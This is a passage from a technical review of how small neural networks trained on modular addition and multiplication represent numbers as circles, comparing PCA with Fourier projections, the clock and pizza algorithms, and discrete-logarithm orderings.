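575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an online release of two training runs with all their checkpoints, is an example. Both networks are one-layer transformers with vectors of length 128. The network for $p=113$ fitted its training examples after 136 passes through the data but took 10,017 passes to reach 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. Both networks ended at 100 per cent, but the plots of the first two principal components looked alike at the start of training, after memorisation and after grokking.

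| | $p=53$ | $p=113$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 2, 20, 25, 9 | 21, 44, 34, 26 |
| Share of the variance, each | 19–26% | 17–27% |
| Share of the variance, all four | 96% | 92% |
| Variance in the top two components | 29% | 30% |

For $p=113$, the eight largest singular values of the embedding are 6.19, 6.00, 5.63, 5.43, 5.18, 4.85, 4.73 and 4.63. Four circles need eight directions, and no two of these are much stronger than the rest. If all eight were equally strong, the plane of the top two would contain a quarter of their variance.

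Training changed the spectrum a great deal, but not the plots. In a random 113×128 matrix, the top two components hold only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. A researcher looking at the singular values would have noticed eight large ones, but would still have had to work out what they were.

The participation ratio of the eight values is

$$\frac{(6.19^2+6.00^2+\cdots+4.63^2)^2}{6.19^4+6.00^4+\cdots+4.63^4}\approx 7.7.$$

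If the remaining 8 per cent of the variance is spread thinly over many directions, the score rises to about 9. The network has four circles, but each counts twice, so either score could be misread as eight or nine separate features. Other networks give similar counts. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a network that used two main frequencies and had 99.5 per cent of its variance in four dimensions. In the transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, 8 to 13 directions per matrix were enough to keep the outputs within 10 per cent of their original values.

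Symmetry explains only part of the near-equality. The clock's shift symmetry doesn't force different circles to have equal strengths, so the similar strengths of frequencies 21 and 44 must come from training.

### One axis from each of two circles?

We can guess from the published numbers what the top plane contains. It can't be the plane of a single circle, because it holds 30 per cent of the variance and the strongest circle holds only 27.2 per cent. The eight squared singular values add up to 229.7. If that sum is the 92 per cent of the variance that belongs to the four circles, the total is about 250, and dividing the sum of each pair of squared values by this total gives the pair's share of the variance.

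| Frequency | Published share | Matching singular values | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 27.2% | 6.19 and 5.43 | 27.1% |
| 44 | 27.1% | 6.00 and 5.63 | 27.1% |
| 34 | 20.2% | 5.18 and 4.85 | 20.1% |
| 26 | 17.3% | 4.73 and 4.63 | 17.5% |

Pairing the first value with the second and the third with the fourth would give 29.7 and 24.5 per cent, neither of which matches a circle. So the top plane may hold one axis from the circle of frequency 21 and one from the circle of frequency 44. A number's horizontal and vertical positions would then follow unrelated waves. The 113 points would look scattered, although they would lie on a tangled curve of the kind *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes as Lissajous-like.

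This is an inference from totals, and another arrangement fits them equally well. The first four components together hold 54.2 per cent of the variance and the two strongest circles hold 54.3, which suggests that both span the same four-dimensional space. The totals don't determine which axes PCA chose within that space. If each of the four axes were an equal mixture of both frequencies, each circle would still have a share of 27.1 per cent.

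Taking the Fourier transform of each component separately would show whether PCA had mixed the frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) did this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* for a network trained on addition modulo 91. The first two components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle, and the next two formed another at frequency 8, so PCA had kept the frequencies apart in that network.

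### Projecting on one frequency

The Fourier transform finds each circle without ranking directions by variance. If $E_n$ is the vector for the number $n$, the coefficient of frequency $k$ is

$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}e^{-2\pi ikn/p}E_n.$$

Its real and imaginary parts span the plane that contains the circle of frequency $k$. When 575-lab projected the embedding onto these planes, all four circles appeared in each network.

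575-lab measures how clean the circles are by their purity, the fraction of the signal in a frequency's plane that oscillates at that frequency. The four purities ranged from 97.6 to 99.6 per cent for $p=113$ and from 98.7 to 99.3 per cent for $p=53$.

The baseline for these values is the purity of a random embedding, which is about 50 per cent because the method picks the plane that favours the chosen frequency. If the embedding vectors have length $d$, each axis of the plane picks up roughly $d$ units of variance from the chosen frequency, which was used to build it, and about one unit from each of the other $p$ or so independent patterns over the numbers. The purity is therefore near $d/(d+p)$, or 53 per cent for $d=128$ and $p=113$. By the same estimate, the baseline for $p=53$ would be about 71 per cent, still far below the measured values.

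The saved checkpoints for $p=113$ show that the circles formed one at a time:

| Frequency | Purity first above 90% (pass) | Share of variance at pass 1,000 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4,100 | 4.7% | 20.2% |
| 21 | 8,400 | 2.8% | 27.2% |
| 44 | 9,600 | 2.2% | 27.1% |
| 26 | 10,300 | 2.4% | 17.3% |

Frequency 34 had a clean circle before training was halfway to the jump in accuracy. Before the circles formed, all four purities fell below the baseline, with frequency 44 falling to 35.9 per cent. The shares and purities hardly changed between pass 15,000 and the end of training at pass 40,000.

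An earlier run with the same settings, random seed and training examples ended with five frequencies instead of four and with 99.84 per cent accuracy. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and 40,000 steps amplified the discrepancies. The earlier run had the same four frequencies as the later one, plus frequency 6. In the later run, frequency 6 grew to 2.8 per cent of the variance by pass 9,000 and then fell to 0.1 per cent, so rounding errors seem to have determined whether this borderline circle survived.

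### PCA and the Fourier transform side by side

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, compared the two methods on the same embedding. Their networks added numbers modulo 59, using embedding vectors of length 128 followed by two hidden layers of 100 neurons. In the embedding they displayed, only the first ten principal components had sizeable singular values. They plotted these components in pairs and also plotted the embedding in the planes of its strongest frequencies.

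Ding and colleagues matched the PCA plots to the Fourier plots by comparing the step between neighbours on each circle. A circle of frequency $k$ puts numbers next to each other when their difference times $k$ is 1 modulo $p$. With $p=5$ and $k=2$, for example, the step is 3 and the order around the circle is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. The steps in the PCA plots corresponded to those in the Fourier plots, but the Fourier circles were clearer. They called PCA "a loose approximation" of the Fourier circles and used the Fourier transform for the rest of their study.

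PCA sometimes works on these networks. It did well in the plot by Liu and colleagues and roughly recovered the circles here, but it showed nothing recognisable in the top plane of the 575-lab networks. This variation is expected because the gaps between the circles' strengths differ from run to run.

The Fourier transform has an advantage over PCA because the researcher chooses it knowing which group the task uses. However, Ding and colleagues point out that when the embedding vectors have at least $p$ dimensions, even a random embedding almost surely has, for any frequency, a linear projection onto a plane that gives a perfect circle. A circle in a well-chosen projection is therefore weak evidence unless its frequency also accounts for much of the variance or the network's answers depend on it.

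### Why one circle is not enough

Ding and colleagues tested that dependence by deleting all but a few frequencies. With one frequency left, the network couldn't add. With two, its loss was still high, and with three, it was close to zero.

The arithmetic of the Fourier algorithm shows why. Suppose the frequencies of the 575-lab network for $p=113$ contribute equally to the output scores, and add them one at a time in order of strength. The lead of the right answer stays small until the third frequency arrives:

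| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 21, 44 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| 21, 44, 34 | 3 | 2.41 | 0.59 |
| 21, 44, 34, 26 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

A network could turn any positive lead into a confident answer by multiplying its scores. To reach a lead of 10, it would have to multiply them by about 6,500 if it used one frequency, but by only 7.5 if it used four. Weight decay penalises the large weights that a single frequency would need.

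McCracken and colleagues estimate that, for a modulus $n$, slightly more than $\ln n$ randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than 0.156 times the number of frequencies. For $n=113$, that means five frequencies and a lead of more than 0.78. Their derivation relies on approximations, so the estimate is not guaranteed, but it agrees with their experiments, in which the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

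Networks without attention have another reason to use several frequencies. In the two-layer networks of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a study by He, Wang and colleagues (2025), each neuron adds its two inputs' weights and applies a nonlinear function. When that function is squaring, the combined signal of all neurons at frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k(x-y)}{p}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(x+y-j)}{p}\right)$$

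for inputs $x$ and $y$ and a possible answer $j$. The second factor peaks at the right answer, but the first depends on how far apart the inputs are. With $p=23$, $k=1$ and inputs 11 apart, it is about 0.005, so this frequency contributes almost nothing. Other frequencies have their weak spots at other differences. If the network uses all of them equally, the right answer scores twice as much as the two strongest false ones, which are $2x$ and $2y$.

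Some networks, however, can work with fewer than three circles. Deleting circles from a trained network only tests that network, so Ding and colleagues also removed frequencies before training. When they left only the frequency that would otherwise have ended up strongest, others reappeared during training and the network finished with four circles. When they left the two that would have ended up strongest, only those two remained, and the loss reached about $10^{-7}$. When they left two random frequencies, the network finished with at least three circles. McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency solutions, but only rarely and at extreme training settings.

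### Why most frequencies disappear

The right answer's lead keeps growing as a network adds frequencies, until the network uses all of them. It is harder to explain why most of the networks above use only a handful.

Training conditions are part of the answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, two-layer networks with 512 neurons used all 11 frequencies for $p=23$ when trained on the complete addition table without weight decay. Ding and colleagues held back a fifth of the table and found that all frequencies also survived without weight decay, but the network failed on unseen pairs. Fewer circles survived as they increased the weight decay. More survived with longer embedding vectors, which they compare to an ecosystem where more resources support more species.

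The random starting weights influence which circles survive. Across many runs, Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived. When they made one frequency much stronger at the start, it survived nearly every time.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, express the leading part of the training signal through statistics of the examples. For modular addition, these statistics take the form of cyclic shifts. The Fourier waves are the eigenvectors of shifts, so each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. This allows several circles to end up about equally strong, because a small lead at one frequency needn't suppress the rest.

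The architecture also matters. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer that receive one-hot inputs directly learn about $n/2$ frequencies, which is all of them. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to roughly the logarithm of $n$, and they say they don't know why. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found differences even among networks that had all grokked. In a transformer, five frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the embedding's strength, though one of the five was frequency 0, which is a constant and not a circle. In two networks without attention, the figure was about 75 per cent.

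The number of frequencies is also separate from the number of neurons that compute with them. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed only how the training method scaled each neuron's updates. With the usual method, the first hidden layer had an effective count of 154 neurons out of 256, measured by a participation ratio of the neurons' outgoing weights. When every neuron's updates were scaled to the same size before the optimizer processed them, the count rose to 254. Both networks used the same Fourier algorithm, so a computation can occupy nearly every neuron in a layer and still decompose into circles.

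## The clock and pizza dispute: one algorithm or several?

Nanda and colleagues repeated their training run with four other random seeds and found the same Fourier algorithm each time, although the number of key frequencies varied. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this algorithm the clock, because it adds angles. They argued that networks can also use such frequencies in another algorithm, the pizza, which works with points inside the circle.

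"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two kinds of one-layer transformer trained on 80 per cent of the addition table modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, in which the weight that one position gives to another depends on the inputs. Model A had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the two embeddings. Both learned to add perfectly.

### On the rim or inside the circle

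Both algorithms start from points on a circle, $E_a=(\cos wa,\sin wa)$ and $E_b=(\cos wb,\sin wb)$. The clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates and combines the products to get the point on the circle at angle $w(a+b)$, as in $\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb=\cos w(a+b)$.

Attention can multiply in this way because it scales one input's vector by a weight that itself depends on the inputs. Constant attention can't. The pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

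$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum of the two angles, or directly opposite it, so pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. On a twelve-hour clock, 2+3 and 11+6 both give 5, but the first midpoint lies towards 2.5 on the dial and the second towards 8.5. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called "pizza".

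Absolute values make opposite points equivalent. The function $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ never differs from $\cos 2t$ by more than 0.17, so it approximately doubles the half angle. Neurons can compute absolute values easily. The usual ReLU function keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, and $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The scores for a possible answer $c$ are then

$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

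The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for hours 2 and 3, 0.26 for 11 and 6, and zero for opposite hours such as 1 and 7. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a pizza algorithm that uses only this circle can't distinguish 1+7 from 2+8. A prime modulus has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones still get weak scores.

Model A had a partial remedy. For each of its three main circles, it had another with twice the frequency, on which nearly opposite numbers become neighbours. The embedding therefore had six visible circles, or twelve directions, but the extra three circles hardly affected the finished network, which was still 99.7 per cent accurate without them.

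### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine of the angle between an output score's gradients with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$, which describe how the score responds to small changes in each. The pizza algorithm depends only on $E_a+E_b$, so its two gradients are identical and it scores 100 per cent. For the clock formula, the cosine is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs.

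Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is 0 for a perfect pizza, because the difference fully determines that score. It is undefined for a perfect clock, because the correct answer always scores 1 and the spread over all pairs is zero. A high value in a trained clock therefore reflects its imperfections.

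| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first six principal components | 91.4% | 100% |

Model A is close to an ideal pizza. Model B is clearly different, but its 33 per cent is well above the zero that an ideal clock would have.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model A's embedding, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the scores for each of the three main circles, against about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The clock formula explains that much because the two formulas' predictions have a correlation of 0.90 over all inputs and answers.

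They then blended learned attention with constant attention in different proportions. Networks with little learned attention tended to be pizzas and those with more tended to be clocks, with wider networks switching at a higher proportion of learned attention. But architecture alone didn't determine the algorithm. After several tries with fully learned attention and a width of 1,024, they got a network that was a pizza by both measures, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. They also expected hybrids, in which some circles act as clocks and others as pizzas.

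### Lissajous curves from perfect circles

These comparisons left out most of the networks. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers passed the test for circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues listed the others as "non-circular", with embeddings such as "Line, Lissajous-like curves", and left them for later study.

A Lissajous curve is the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Two perfect circles can produce one. Suppose an embedding places the hours of a twelve-hour clock on a circle of frequency 1 and, in a separate plane, on a circle of frequency 2. Hour $n$ then has the coordinates $\cos 30^\circ n$, $\sin 30^\circ n$, $\cos 60^\circ n$ and $\sin 60^\circ n$. A plot of the first coordinate against the last takes one axis from each circle:

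| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Vertical | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

The points trace a figure of eight, and hours 3 and 9 coincide at its centre even though they are opposite on the first circle. If the vertical axis is $\cos 60^\circ n$ instead, the same embedding gives the parabola $y=2x^2-1$, which looks like a bent line. The top plane of the 575-lab network for $p=113$ may be an example of this.

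McCracken and colleagues checked the idea on their network for addition modulo 91, in which PCA had separated the circles. When they plotted components from two different circles against each other, they got Lissajous curves. They wrote that this answers all the open problems about non-circular embeddings.

PCA can also produce waves from data that contain none. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes such "phantom oscillations", in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. The network modulo 91 doesn't fit that description, because its components come in pairs that share a frequency, and the highest frequency explains the most variance. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) checks for loops without choosing a plane. It uses persistent homology, which detects holes in a cloud of points, and finds that loops appear in the embedding when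 the network groks.

### Which non-circular cases remain

One network can't account for all the cases, and Zhong and colleagues' test makes the Lissajous explanation less complete than it looks. They measured the share of each of the first four components' variance at its strongest frequency, and required these shares to average at least 99.5 per cent. A pure wave scores 100 per cent whatever the frequencies of the other components. The figure of eight above would therefore pass as circular, so a mismatched choice of axes can't be why a network failed the test.

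A network can fail the test because PCA mixes frequencies within components. A component that mixes two frequencies equally scores only 50 per cent, and a rotation of just over 4 degrees in all four components is enough to fail. Slight noise can cause such a rotation when two circles are almost equally strong. Some of the "non-circular" networks may therefore have had intact circles that PCA blended. Projecting each embedding onto one frequency at a time would show how many.

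The test can also pass an embedding that isn't circular. Suppose a frequency's cosine part has size $A$ and its sine part has size $B$. Each component is a pure wave and scores 100 per cent, but the points $(A\cos wn, B\sin wn)$ lie on an ellipse if the sizes differ, and on a line if $B=0$. On the twelve-hour clock, such a line puts 1 and 11 at the same place, so the network can't distinguish them at that frequency. Rotating the axes can't turn an ellipse into a circle, and the ellipse's singular values are unequal, whereas shift symmetry would require them to be equal.

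The "line" that Zhong and colleagues displayed is a single component whose values rise roughly in a straight line once the numbers are in a suitable order. A straight ramp contains a base frequency and its multiples, with the base frequency accounting for only about 61 per cent of the variance, so picking axes from separate pure circles can't produce it. In about a quarter of their runs, McCracken and colleagues found neurons that combine several multiples of one frequency, but they didn't connect these neurons to the line.

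### All the neurons of one frequency

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the distinction between clock and pizza. They grouped the first-layer neurons by dominant frequency and studied the surface, or manifold, that the combined inputs of each group's neurons form over all pairs $(a,b)$, rather than starting from the outputs.

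Their analysis assumes that each neuron receives the simple signal

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

before its nonlinear function. If every neuron has $\phi_L=\phi_R=\phi$, the signal equals

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

All the neurons then depend on just two quantities, the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint up to a factor of two. The pairs fill a disc, and the matrix of signals has rank 2. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$ separately, so the pairs lie on a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions and the rank is 4. A single frequency can therefore account for either two or four strong directions in a layer.

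The study compared four architectures trained modulo 59: transformers with constant and with ordinary attention, and two networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that concatenates them. It also examined downloaded copies of Models A and B. In both models and in the network that adds embeddings, two principal components held more than 99 per cent of the variance of the neurons for a given frequency, and the plot was a disc. Model B, the original clock, therefore had the geometry of a pizza. In the network that concatenates embeddings, four components held about 25 per cent each.

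According to their appendix, they trained 703 networks of each kind, though their main text could mean 703 in total. For each neuron, they recorded the pair $(a,b)$ that activates it most. This pair has $a=b$ if the neuron's two phases match. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the resulting distributions.

| Architectures compared | Discrepancy |
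|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 |

The two kinds of transformer are much closer to each other than to either of the other networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted holes in the manifolds of networks with one to three layers, using 100 seeds for each. The first layer's manifold was usually a disc in both kinds of transformer and usually a torus in the side-by-side networks, while the manifolds of later layers approached a circle. They concluded that all the architectures map a torus, or a flattened version of one, to the circle of answers, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

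Their theorem alone can't establish that conclusion, because it assumes simple neurons, which already rules out a first layer that receives $\cos(w(a+b))$. The support comes from experiments in which McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with fitted simple waves, and the networks kept full accuracy over a large range of learning rates and weight decays.

### From matching to independent phases

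A short calculation shows how closely the clock and pizza formulas are related. Give each neuron the output weight $\cos(wc+\phi_L+\phi_R)$, apply ReLU to its signal, and average over many neurons with evenly spread phases. The score for answer $c$ is

$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))\quad\text{if }\phi_L=\phi_R,$$

$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(w(a+b-c))\quad\text{if the phases are independent.}$$

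Matching phases give the pizza formula exactly, and independent phases give the clock formula, even though no attention layer multiplies anything. Wang and colleagues proved that the probability that a ReLU network with independent phases gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly interprets the neurons in pizza networks as numerically computing an integral.

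This explains a result that surprised Zhong and colleagues. One of their networks had no attention and received the two embeddings side by side, yet its distance irrelevance was very high, as a clock's would be. Because the network has separate weights for $a$ and $b$, the phases can differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore argue that the two measures detect whether the phases match, not whether attention multiplies.

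### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken and colleagues had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both algorithms. The Chinese remainder theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A wave of frequency 7 modulo 91 repeats every 13 steps, so neurons with this frequency can compute the remainder when dividing by 13.

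A prime modulus has no such factors, but waves can still nearly repeat. Modulo 59, a wave of frequency 15 almost repeats every four steps, because $4\times15=60$ is 1 more than 59. A neuron that responds most strongly to $a$ therefore responds almost as strongly to $a+4$ and $a-4$. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers like these an approximate coset. An exact coset here is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus. Each frequency favours a different set of possible answers, and only the right answer is near the centre of all of them.

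Their estimate of the number of frequencies is the one behind the $\ln n$ rule in the previous section. For the right answer to lead every wrong one by at least $\delta m$ with probability $\rho$, the number of frequencies $m$ should satisfy

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

With $n=59$ and $\delta=0.156$, this means five frequencies for an even chance and seven for a 95 per cent chance. For fixed $\delta$ and $\rho$, the count is $O(\log n)$, so it grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues observed logarithmic growth for moduli up to 4,013 in transformers with either kind of attention and up to 4,999 in networks without attention.

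The evidence for the comparison with remainders is more mixed. Networks trained modulo 66 learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies. But over 100,000 runs modulo 91, all frequencies occurred about equally often, as they did for the prime 89. The account is also very general, since McCracken and colleagues note that any wave-like neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. It explains what clocks and pizzas have in common, but was not meant to show that their circuits are identical.

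### What Zhong and colleagues could reply

Zhong and colleagues defined the pizza by its output pattern rather than by its circuit. They had shown that any symmetric linear combination of the cosines and sines of $wa$ and $wb$ contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$, so many circuits can produce the same pattern. By that definition, two networks with the same first-layer disc can still use different algorithms if their outputs depend differently on $a-b$. Models A and B differed in this way, with distance irrelevances of 0.17 and 0.85.

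The reanalysis doesn't remove that difference. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all triples $(a,b,c)$ and distance irrelevance over all pairs $(a,b)$, the two kinds of transformer overlapped, and neither measure always told them apart. But the discrepancy between them was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity and 0.208 for distance irrelevance, well above the 0.034 for the phases. Some first-layer neurons in the networks with ordinary attention contained a clock term in $a+b$ alongside the simple signal. In the workshop abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write that "both architectures contain both motifs", with clock interactions emerging in later layers and in the output scores.

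A plane with 99 per cent of the variance may not contain everything that affects the output. The small remainder could help Model B with nearly opposite numbers, where the disc gives almost no signal. Deleting the remainder and measuring distance irrelevance again would test this.

Later work hasn't settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that several algorithms exist, and McCracken and colleagues with unifying them. The results so far fit a single family of circuits better than two separate families. Most first-layer neurons in both kinds of transformer compute the pizza algorithm's sum, while differences in phase and a few clock terms change how strongly the outputs depend on $a-b$.

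## Multiplication modulo a prime: the right basis depends on the right group

The Fourier transform revealed circles in the addition networks because researchers applied it to the numbers in counting order. Adding 1 moves every number one place along that order, but multiplying by 3 scrambles that order. To see circles in a network that multiplies, researchers must first put the numbers in an order that suits multiplication.

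Such an order has to leave out zero, because no operation undoes multiplication by zero. The other $p-1$ numbers form a group under multiplication modulo $p$, and this group is cyclic. It has a generator, a number $g$ whose powers run through the whole group. With $p=7$ and $g=3$, each power is three times the previous one, modulo 7:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
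| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the discrete logarithm of the number below it. Since $g^\alpha g^\beta=g^{\alpha+\beta}$, multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo $p-1$. For 4×5 modulo 7, the logarithms are also 4 and 5. They add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, so the product is $3^3=27$, or 6 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. A network can therefore multiply on a clock with $p-1$ hours if its embedding places each number at the hour of its logarithm.

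### One wave that looks like many

The slowest wave on the six-hour clock is $\cos(60^\circ\log n)$. In logarithmic order, its values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. In counting order, from 1 to 6, they are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. With the value 0 at $n=0$, an ordinary Fourier transform modulo 7 divides the power of this wave and its sine partner as follows:

| Ordinary frequency | Cosine wave | Sine wave | Both together |
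|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| 2 | 24% | 42% | 33% |
| 3 | 66% | 1% | 33% |

The circle that the two waves form has exactly equal power at all three frequencies, and symmetry guarantees equal power for every prime. The two waves combine into $z(n)=e^{2\pi i\log n/(p-1)}$. Replacing $n$ by $gn$ adds 1 to the logarithm, which multiplies $z$ by a constant of length 1 and leaves its power at every ordinary frequency unchanged. The same replacement turns an ordinary wave of frequency $k$ into one of frequency $gk$, so $z$ must have equal power at $k$ and $gk$. Repeating this step reaches every nonzero frequency. *A converse to a theorem of Gauss on Gauss sums* (2024) calls this equality "a classical fact".

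This problem is separate from the mixing that equal singular values cause. Reordering the rows of an embedding leaves its singular values unchanged and only rearranges the entries of its singular vectors. If PCA finds the plane of a circle, a scatter plot still shows the circle, with its labels in an unfamiliar order, but a graph of one component against $n$ looks like noise.

### All frequencies, or four

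In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found such a flat spectrum in one-layer transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97. These networks used all the ordinary frequencies about equally, with stronger cosines than sines, whereas the networks trained on addition used only a few frequencies.

One of their experiments suggested that the underlying algorithm was nevertheless the same. They froze the inner layers of a network that had learned addition and trained only a new embedding and output matrix for multiplication. The network grokked, and going from multiplication to addition worked too. But reusing an addition network's embedding for multiplication hurt performance. Discrete logarithms would explain both results, because layers that add angles can do so regardless of which number is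 assigned to each angle.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* tested this explanation by analysing one network in both orders. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113, with the training settings Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. In the table, the Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a few dominate.

| | Counting order | Logarithmic order |
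|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies (participation ratio) | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four strong frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. The first three each form a circle, which spans two directions. The last is half of 112, so it has no partner and forms a line, which spans one. Together they span seven directions.

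These frequencies may also explain the cosine bias that Furuta and colleagues saw. The logarithm of −1 is $(p-1)/2$, so a wave of even logarithmic frequency has the same value at $n$ and $-n$. In counting order, such a wave consists entirely of cosines, while a wave of odd frequency consists entirely of sines. A network whose even frequencies are stronger will therefore show a cosine bias, but it still needs at least one odd frequency to distinguish $n$ from $-n$. In the network modulo 113, that frequency is 47.

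*The Discrete-Log Clock* reports sparse logarithmic spectra for ten primes, with four to seven key frequencies each. For $p=113$, about 80 per cent of random seeds produced the mechanism, and the study doesn't describe what the other networks did.

### Earlier uses of the logarithmic order

Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) had already switched to logarithms in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, although *The Discrete-Log Clock* states that they, too, analysed multiplication in counting order. They wrote down exact weights for a two-layer network that multiplies, using waves in $\log n$ and a separate neuron for zero. They found similar waves in networks trained modulo 97 after reordering the weights.

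The structure also appears outside neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) used kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. The method repeatedly fits one and then amplifies the input directions that most affect its predictions. The resulting matrix for multiplication modulo 61 had no visible pattern. Sorting its rows and columns by logarithm made the blocks that relate one input to the other circulant, like the clock matrices whose singular values come in pairs. Networks with one hidden layer gave the same result.

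Mallinar and colleagues then transformed the inputs before training, using a random circulant matrix sorted by logarithm for multiplication. Neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the table reached full accuracy on unseen pairs within several hundred passes, while networks without the transformation had not reached it after 3,000. A random circulant matrix contains every frequency at an arbitrary strength, so the networks benefited from the symmetry itself, not from a particular choice of circles.

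If the modulus isn't prime, one ordering of the numbers may not be enough. Modulo 165, for example, no number undoes multiplication by 5, so the nonzero numbers don't form a group. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165, and each class is a group. Modulo 6, likewise, 2 and 4 form a group in which multiplying by 4 changes nothing (4×2 gives 2, and 4×4 gives 4). When Chen and colleagues applied a separate Fourier transform to each class of a trained transformer's embedding, a small share of the frequencies held over 94 per cent of the power in every class large enough to analyse.

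### Nudging a network along its training updates

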